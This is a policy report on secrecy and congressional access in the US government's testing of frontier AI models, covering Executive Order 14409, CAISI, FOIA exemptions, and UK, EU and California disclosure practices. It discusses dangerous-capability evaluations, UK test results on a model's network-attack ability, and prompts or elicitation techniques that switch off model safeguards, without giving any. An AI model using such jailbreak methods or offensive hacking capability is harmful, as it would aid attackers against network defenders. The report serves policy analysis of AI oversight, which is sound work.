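# Secrecy and Congressional Access in the US Government's Oversight of AI Models

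## How the US government tests AI models, and how the process was closed

The federal government oversees the most capable AI models in the United States mainly by testing them under agreements with the companies that build them. In 2026, President Donald Trump's administration moved much of this work out of public view. It set up a new review for models with strong hacking abilities, classified the core of that review, and withheld the rules for participating companies. Officials also reportedly told the government's civilian testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

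### What the tests measure, and who runs them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models are hard to judge because their abilities are general. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can usually find the same flaw for an attacker. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far a model could help someone do grave harm, for instance by breaking into networks or making a biological weapon. The tester gives the model relevant tasks, scores its answers, and compares the score with what other models or unaided people can achieve. The resulting conclusion about whether the model has the capability is called a dangerous-capability finding.

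One example of the method is DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026 that Scale AI, a company that builds test sets, developed with CAISI. As FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test consists of 600 questions whose answers could serve a harmless purpose or a harmful one. Scale wanted to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives a user beyond what the user already knows. The company tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time. The best scored about 67%. The models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale announced these scores but withholds the test data, because a model trained on a test can do well on it without having the underlying ability.

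Other tests examine safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both abilities and safeguards in 21 pages. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning its maker, Z.ai, has published its numerical parameters and anyone can run a copy. CAISI rated its hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and called its safeguards and security mixed. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the report on 17 July and cautioned on its page for the assessment that whoever hosts such a model can bypass the safeguards (NIST, 2026).

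Developers run similar tests on their own models before release. They also bring in independent evaluation firms, but they can limit those firms' access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

CAISI has been the main tester inside government. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It obtains models through voluntary agreements, first with OpenAI and Anthropic and since the spring of 2026 also with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements with OpenAI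 and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Anything CAISI published about those companies' models was therefore voluntary.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, took on a formal part in the testing in June 2026. This matters for secrecy because the NSA's part is classified, while the centre's job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks. That job is described on the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries its present name.

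Classified information is government information that officials restrict by a formal marking because its disclosure could damage national security. The marking has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), based on how serious the damage could be. To read a classified document, an official ordinarily needs both a clearance and a job-related reason. Confidential business information is a separate category, covering trade secrets and other company material that the government holds and the law protects from public release. A document in neither category can still be hard to get. For example, an unclassified CAISI report may be unavailable simply because nobody has decided to publish it.

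### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Much of the order is about defending computer networks, and Section 3 sets up the review of frontier models. The source for the next few paragraphs is the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), except where another source is named.

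The section begins by putting three officials in charge: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, which ended on 1 August. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

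Under clause (a), these officials must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cyber policy), the President's science adviser, CISA and others. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that gave excellent help with nerve agents but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the category. The text contains no number or test for the threshold, and the Congressional Research Service lists the missing definition among the points Congress might take up. Officials may share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", the only readers outside government mentioned in the clause.

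Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers. It would let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government could also jointly choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

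The text places the 30-day window before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may happen well before any public launch. Press accounts usually describe it as a window before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers a week complies with the terms. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These conditions protect the company as much as the country, and they would apply to a covered model even if nothing about it were classified.

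Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a later provision, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in such a scheme: major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. However, clause (c) applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. The same month, it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

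No clause requires the agencies to publish the framework, the threshold, the list of covered models or any finding, and none requires a report to Congress. But the text does not require secrecy for everything either. In clause (a), the word "classified" applies to the benchmarking process. Clause (b) does not specify whether the public may read the framework, which left that decision to officials.

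Three days after the order, Trump issued a companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The agencies that examine frontier models for danger are therefore also customers for them.

### The June directive and the August decision

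The first reported step towards closure came within a week of the signing. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. The Journal identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the directive. It also named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a winner from the order, which does not mean he gave the instruction.

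The only reason given for the pause is implementation of the order. The Journal described growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons as background, but no official has cited that concern as a reason for the decision. The Journal also reported that some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. Its sources expected CAISI to continue testing internally. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, a statement that neither confirms nor denies the directive.

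CAISI's publications since then allow a partial check. In early June, NIST's list of the centre's publications contained evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, guidance on testing methods, and joint pre-deployment tests with the British government's AI institute that dated from the centre's years as the AI Safety Institute. By late November, NIST had added assessments of GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, a joint publication with the British institute, and practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping.

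Both of the GLM assessments that survived the pause concern Chinese models that anyone can download, so CAISI had no company secrets or unreleased products to protect. Either the pause never extended to foreign models or officials made exceptions for them. The list also suggests that the public record on American models was thin before June. CAISI's recent reports do contain some information about American models, but for comparison with foreign ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, compares the Chinese model with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the Journal's sources are right, the directive cut off a source that had given the public rather little information about American companies.

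The second step concerned the rules. On Tuesday 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, White House staff met AI companies to go over the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the administration would show the details only to companies taking part in the process. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, cited her own unnamed sources in reporting the same and said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. Axios called the framework "recently completed", but Forlini wrote of a "current draft" and was unsure whether it was final.

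The White House declined to comment to Axios. Forlini could not establish whether national security, a wish to avoid outside researchers' views or something else motivated the decision. Unlike the June pause, the August decision came with no reported reason. It left outsiders guessing about matters the order had not settled. Axios noted that nobody outside the process knew which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they could include allied governments.

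Meanwhile, the government was reviewing new models. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### A new name for the centre and a new task force

On 29 September Trump signed another order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord the same day. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Agencies throughout the executive branch now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and under guidance to the Marine Corps the new term covers the same technologies and does not change the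 existing security and privacy rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By 28 October, FedScoop was calling the center "recently renamed". The new name is official and appears on NIST's pages.

There is much less evidence for a reported change in whom the centre answers to. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics cited in the story fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the President might bring the centre prominence and money.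 They could both be right, since an informal arrangement leaves no public rule about who may change a finding.

The centre is poorly placed to resist such pressure. It has had no permanent director since about the summer. The Associated Press reports that one director lost the post within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The same story puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The two budget figures may count different things, but on either one the centre is tiny compared with the companies it tests.

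Authority over AI policy has moved towards the intelligence and defence officials around the President. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

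Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration treats model safety as a security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. The membership partly supports his view, but Ferguson heads a consumer-protection agency, and Trump promised in his announcement to engage with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

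The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported the Force's opening decision, which was to commission a study of AI risk from the President's council of science advisers. The council is to examine threats to computer networks and critical infrastructure, biological risks, applications that can be used for good or harm, and what the task force calls "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that Clayton and Cairncross, the official whom the Journal linked to the June directive, run a working group on the September accord, and that Michael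 is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will work for the companies they audit, and the White House statement, as Reuters reports it, includes no role for Congress.

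### The November 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January they will chair the committees, which will let them control hearings and issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has already joked about how many subpoenas there will be.

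It is not yet settled who will use these powers on AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee on AI. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

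The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, several weeks after the new Congress convenes. The executive branch, which holds the framework and the test results, remains under Trump until January 2029.

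## Which parts of the process could be public

The White House withheld the entire voluntary framework, but a review of a frontier model produces several kinds of information, and some would help an attacker far more than others. The table divides the process into six parts. In it, "adversary" usually means a foreign intelligence service or a criminal, but it can also mean a business rival or a developer who wants to game a test. "Outsiders" means everyone without access to the process, including smaller AI companies, business customers, independent researchers and voters.

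| Part | What it contains | What an adversary would gain from disclosure | What outsiders lose from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Which models qualify for review, who designates them, how long a review may take, who gets early access | Little from the procedure; more from exact thresholds, which show what officials fear | Developers cannot predict whether the rules reach them, and nobody can check that officials follow them |
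| Test items and methods | Questions, simulated networks, answer keys, scoring, and techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | A chance to train a model on the test, and sometimes a list of hazardous problems | Researchers cannot repeat the test or judge whether it measures what the testers claim |
| Findings about a model | What the model can and cannot do, and how well its safeguards hold | Knowledge of which model to use or steal, and where its safeguards fail | Network defenders and customers do not know what they face |
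| Company secrets learned during testing | Design, training data, unreleased products, security arrangements | Technology to copy and clues for stealing the model | Usually little, unless a company guards its model badly |
| The decision and its reasons | Whether officials designated, cleared, delayed or restricted a model, on what authority and why | A hint that a restricted model is powerful | Nobody can tell whether similar models got similar treatment |
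| Statistics | How many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what outcome | Almost nothing, unless the numbers are small enough to identify a model | No way to tell whether the process is working |

### Which details would help an attacker

Most of the rules would be useless to a hacker, since a deadline or a list of the officials who sign off reveals nothing about any model. The definition of a covered frontier model is more sensitive in principle, but the reported version is very general. Sources told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models, whose makers keep the parameters private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that, but a company that builds open models would want to know it. Axios also reported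 that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so even a company that has read the rules may be unsure whether they apply to its next model.

Companies that missed the White House briefing know even less. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, since they would be volunteering for a process they had not read about. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), smaller and open-source developers also fear that the framework will entrench closed models in the market because those models can pass as "government-approved".

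The case for secrecy is much stronger for test items. Publishing them would spoil the test, which is why Scale withholds the DualChem questions. In chemistry and biology, the questions themselves can also be hazardous. The case is more mixed for methods. A tester can describe the type of task, the number of attempts and the scoring without releasing the tasks. However, some techniques for drawing out a model's full ability would be equally useful to a criminal, because they work by getting the model to stop refusing.

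Findings range from bare scores to details that an attacker could use directly. An attacker who reads that a model solves most expert hacking exercises learns that the model is worth trying, but a prompt that reliably switches off its safeguards is a working tool. Publishing that prompt becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw, so whether a finding should be public can change within weeks.

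The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the programme may face more probing questions about the design of their models, their training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. An adversary might steal company secrets that the government never published. That is a reason to collect less of this material and guard it well, whatever officials decide about the other parts of the process.

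The government's decisions are harder to hide than its findings. De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI policy, proposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that every review end in one of five outcomes: the developer may proceed, may proceed with conditions, may deploy the model only to a limited group, must wait for a bounded period while officials gather evidence, or faces a restriction under a named legal authority. De Mooy notes that the government's export-control order against Anthropic shut down the company's frontier models for nineteen days and affected all downstream customers. An outcome like that can't be kept secret, so the government can withhold only its reasons, which may contain a sensitive finding, a company secret or neither.

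The public also lacks basic numbers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or even say who had taken part. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview. De Mooy wants annual unclassified figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so if an annual report listed one restricted model and a 28-day review, people in the industry could probably work out which model it was. Officials could give ranges or group several years together, though this would make the figures less useful.

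### What the law allows the government to withhold

The government can keep any of the six parts from the public by not publishing it, and nothing in Executive Order 14409 prevents that. But anyone may request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The exemptions that fit best here cover classified information, confidential business information and internal deliberation.

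The exemption for classified information has two conditions, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* reproduces. An executive order must authorise secrecy for that kind of information, and the information must be "in fact properly classified" under the order. In principle, therefore, marking a document as classified is not enough to exempt it, although judges usually defer to agencies about what would harm national security.

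The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the criteria for classification. Officials may classify information only if they expect its disclosure to damage national security and it concerns certain subjects, such as the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security. They may not classify something to hide an error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

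Detailed findings about hacking ability, the test items behind them and exact thresholds easily meet the criteria for classification. A timetable or an annual count does not meet them as easily, because an official would struggle to describe the damage from releasing it. Executive Order 14409 fits this division because it requires classification only for the benchmarking. Classification also applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer that runs its own hacking test before any government review can publish the result.

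A separate exemption covers confidential business information that the company itself keeps private. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to release such material without authority. Together these laws cover what a tester learns about a model's design, and probably the test results for unannounced models. They do not cover rules that officials wrote, since no company supplied them. Because the protection exists for the company's benefit, a developer can agree to disclosure.

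The exemption for internal deliberation lets agencies withhold drafts and advice so that officials can argue candidly before they decide. It does not cover the decision itself, and the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that it never protects an agency's final opinions. It also applies only to communications within and between agencies. The exemption could protect an NSA analyst's memo recommending that the director designate a particular model. It is a poor fit for the voluntary framework, because the framework is no longer a draft, according to CBS News, and officials have shown it to companies.

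On these three grounds, the government would have trouble justifying secrecy for the general rules, for the outcome of a review once the model is public, and for statistics. But Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its functions and activities, and courts have read it broadly. Because the NSA's director designates covered frontier models, the agency could try to use Section 6 to withhold its thresholds, its decisions and even its statistics. The Treasury, which shares responsibility for the framework, has no statute that broad, so what the public can demand depends partly on which agency does the work.

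### Published thresholds in export control

Tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail about the same process, is a familiar way to handle technology with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service compares the treatment of AI models under Executive Order 14409 with that of sensors, lasers and avionics, which are subject to export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement.

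De Mooy draws on the same comparison. For decades, she writes, the US government has published technical thresholds in its export rules so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The Commerce Department's control list, for example, uses a key length of 56 bits as a dividing line for common kinds of encryption. An exporter can check a product against the list without knowing what the NSA can decrypt. The claim that the methods are classified rests on De Mooy's account, but it is plausible for encryption, where a limit may be based on what the government can break.

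The comparison is imperfect because an AI model's hacking ability, unlike a key length, can't be read off its design. Somebody has to test for it, and the result depends on the test. De Mooy proposes publishing a simple screen and keeping the detailed benchmarks classified. The usual screen is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An earlier federal threshold was 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. A developer knows a model's training compute roughly in advance, but it doesn't measure what the finished model can do to a network.

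De Mooy acknowledges that compute is a flawed measure. A developer can plan a training run to stay just below the threshold. Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, and cheap additional training can change what a model does without moving it over the threshold. She therefore treats compute as an administrative device for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It has to be paired with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after the original training.

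### The British practice of publishing results on named models

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes findings about named frontier models from American companies, though the American process now keeps such findings secret. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports how well an Anthropic model could hack.

The institute first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. This rate was an average over five runs, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes.

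The second kind of test was closer to a real intrusion. The institute had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The institute cautioned against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network before reaching the industrial part.

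The post also describes the limits of the tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that a well-run company would use, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

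The institute does not list what it held back, but the post contains no exercises or solutions, no record of the commands the model used, no description of a vulnerability that somebody could exploit elsewhere, and nothing about how Anthropic built the model. The post does give the scores and their limits, outline the methods, and refer readers to a paper for more about the simulated network.

This is good evidence that a government can publish a finding about a serious hacking ability in a form that defenders can use. It is weaker evidence that doing so is harmless, because nobody has measured whether attackers learned anything from the post beyond the fact that the model was worth having. The US government cannot keep that fact from them by staying silent, as long as the UK government publishes results on the same companies' models.

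These findings also go out of date quickly. Within about a month, according to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos had completed all of the institute's cyberattack simulations. The institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Executive Order 13526, by contrast, ordinarily keeps information classified for ten years when an official cannot name an earlier date. For a finding about an AI model, officials could set an earlier date by tying it to an event, such as the repair of a safeguard or the public release of a model with the same ability.

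### Full reports for the regulator and summaries for the public in Europe

The European Union relies on companies to report their own tests. Article 78 of its AI Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests at stake, which include trade secrets, national security and the effective implementation of the Act.

For the most advanced models, the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies what a company must send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company submits its general safety framework without redactions. It also files a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up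 to 15 business days for the rest.

The model report is far more detailed than anything AISI published about Mythos Preview. It contains every evaluation result relevant to the model's serious risks, along with the tasks, the scoring and the methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations, so officials can interpret the results themselves. The company describes its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures and, in general terms, its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

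The public gets much less information. A company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks, and it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The wording leaves much to the judgement of the company, which has an interest in publishing little.

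Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized Article 78 more sharply, arguing that regulators must meet an undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming a trade secret. This criticism applies less to companies that have signed the code, because they have promised to send their reports unredacted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

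The code makes an exception for redactions required by the national security laws that apply to a company. An American developer that knows the result of a classified NSA test might therefore have to leave it out of its European report. The developer could still report its own tests of the same ability. European officials would then have a detailed report on the model but not know how the American government rated it.

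### Public frameworks and confidential reports in California

California gives the public more information than the EU does, but gives its officials less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do when a model reaches them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

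The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal. This is useful because readers can at least see that something is missing and why. An agency could do the same when it publishes a decision, for instance by stating that it left out two paragraphs about a specific vulnerability. A pending federal bill, described in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, would have large developers publish redacted audit reports.

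Other information goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, within 15 days. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

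From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents. The report will not cover the assessments of internal use, and the clause that lets officials pass individual reports to the legislature mentions only incident reports and reports from employees who raise concerns. Companies may also be easy to identify despite the anonymisation, because so few are large enough to have the main reporting duties.

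California's law shows that a legislature can require developers to publish their rules and thresholds while exempting the most sensitive reports. It is an incomplete guide to the federal process, because the state does not test frontier models under this law and so never has to decide how to publish its own findings of dangerous capabilities.

### When a threshold gives away the finding

The division between public rules and secret findings is harder to maintain when a rule is very specific. Suppose officials designate any model that can take over a particular make of water-treatment controller, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts. If they publish that rule and then announce that a named model is covered, they tell attackers which model to use and which equipment to attack. The rule alone would reveal which equipment the government considers vulnerable.

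If officials announce only that they have designated a model, readers learn that its score on the classified benchmark passed some unknown threshold. If officials publish only the threshold, readers learn what score worries the government. Publishing both reveals that the model scored at least that high. If officials publish two thresholds and announce that a model passed the lower but not the higher, readers know that its score is at least the lower threshold and below the higher one. Dividing the scale more finely would narrow that range and bring officials closer to publishing the score itself.

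The government can publish precise thresholds or promptly publish a list of designated models, but doing both would roughly reveal the findings. It could instead describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to carry out a multi-stage attack on a company network without human help, and classify the exact score and the target. American law already has a similar structure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress often writes a general definition into a statute and lets an agency issue and update a more detailed one. The paper's reasons for this arrangement are legitimacy and technical flexibility, but the same arrangement could also keep the sensitive detail in a classified annex.

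A general description would not let developers predict whether a model will face review, which De Mooy thinks they should be able to do before a training run ends. California's law similarly requires the state's technology department, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can determine in advance that the law covers them and whether others can verify it. Publishing *t* would not give developers advance warning, because a model cannot be scored before it exists and developers cannot run a test whose items are secret. A public compute screen would give them that warning without revealing anything about hacking ability, but officials would review some harmless models and would need another way to catch dangerous ones below the compute threshold.

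Publishing a threshold would be a security problem only if it named a particular target or technique, and the classified benchmark may well contain thresholds like that. Britain's AISI has already published the finding that a named model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, so a threshold no more specific than that would tell attackers little new. The reported American definition, which leaves "state-of-the-art" capabilities undefined, is too vague to reveal anything useful to them.

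Secrecy is justified for such a threshold, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. They also cannot find out whether the NSA's director cleared one company's model and designated another company's model that had the same score. Only somebody who could see the threshold, the scores and the decisions together could check that.

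## The case for keeping oversight closed

No official has published a full argument for closing the process. The government came closest in October 2026, when a nonprofit was suing to obtain the voluntary framework and officials had to name legal grounds for withholding it. They claimed that disclosure would damage national security but did not explain how, so testing the argument requires filling in some of the reasoning.

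### What the government has said

On 3 August, the day before White House staff briefed AI companies on the framework, an official told Axios that the administration was not "going to broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In that comment, the official claimed a right to stay silent but gave no reason for doing so. After the briefing, the White House did not respond to a question about its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

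Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

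The records are the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, a draft executive order of the same length, and 28 messages to AI companies that identify the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a covered model. For the framework, the government cited national security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice. For the messages, it cited national security and the 2015 Act again. It also claimed confidential business information, because officials had drawn the partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

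The national security claim is somewhat inconsistent with the official's comment in August, which implied that at least some of the withheld material was unclassified. Officials may have classified parts of the framework from the start or later.

The full argument needs six premises. The government has asserted only two of them, one of them in part.

| Premise | Who has asserted it | What it would justify withholding, if true |
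|---|---|---|
| 1. Findings tell attackers which model to use and for what | Supplied here, as one way to explain the claimed damage to national security | Findings, the names of designated models, and thresholds that reveal a target |
| 2. Attackers would learn this before defenders could act | Supplied here, for the same purpose | Findings and the reasons for decisions, for a limited time |
| 3. Developers can train models on published tests or game them | Supplied here, from common practice among testers | Test items and some methods |
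| 4. Developers share more when the government promises confidentiality | The government, in part, through its claims about customer lists and shared cybersecurity information | Company secrets, findings about unreleased models, and partner lists that expose customers |
| 5. The state gains an advantage from knowing first | Supplied here; supporters of early NSA access argue part of it | Findings, exact thresholds and methods, while the advantage lasts |
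| 6. Partial publication does not give enough protection | The government, as a legal claim that it could not separate out anything to release | All six parts of the process, including statistics |

### Premise 1: findings tell attackers which model to use

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In his terms, a prompt that switches off a model's safeguards is a data hazard, meaning the text itself is dangerous. A high hacking score is closer to an attention hazard, because it points attackers to an ability they could have discovered themselves.

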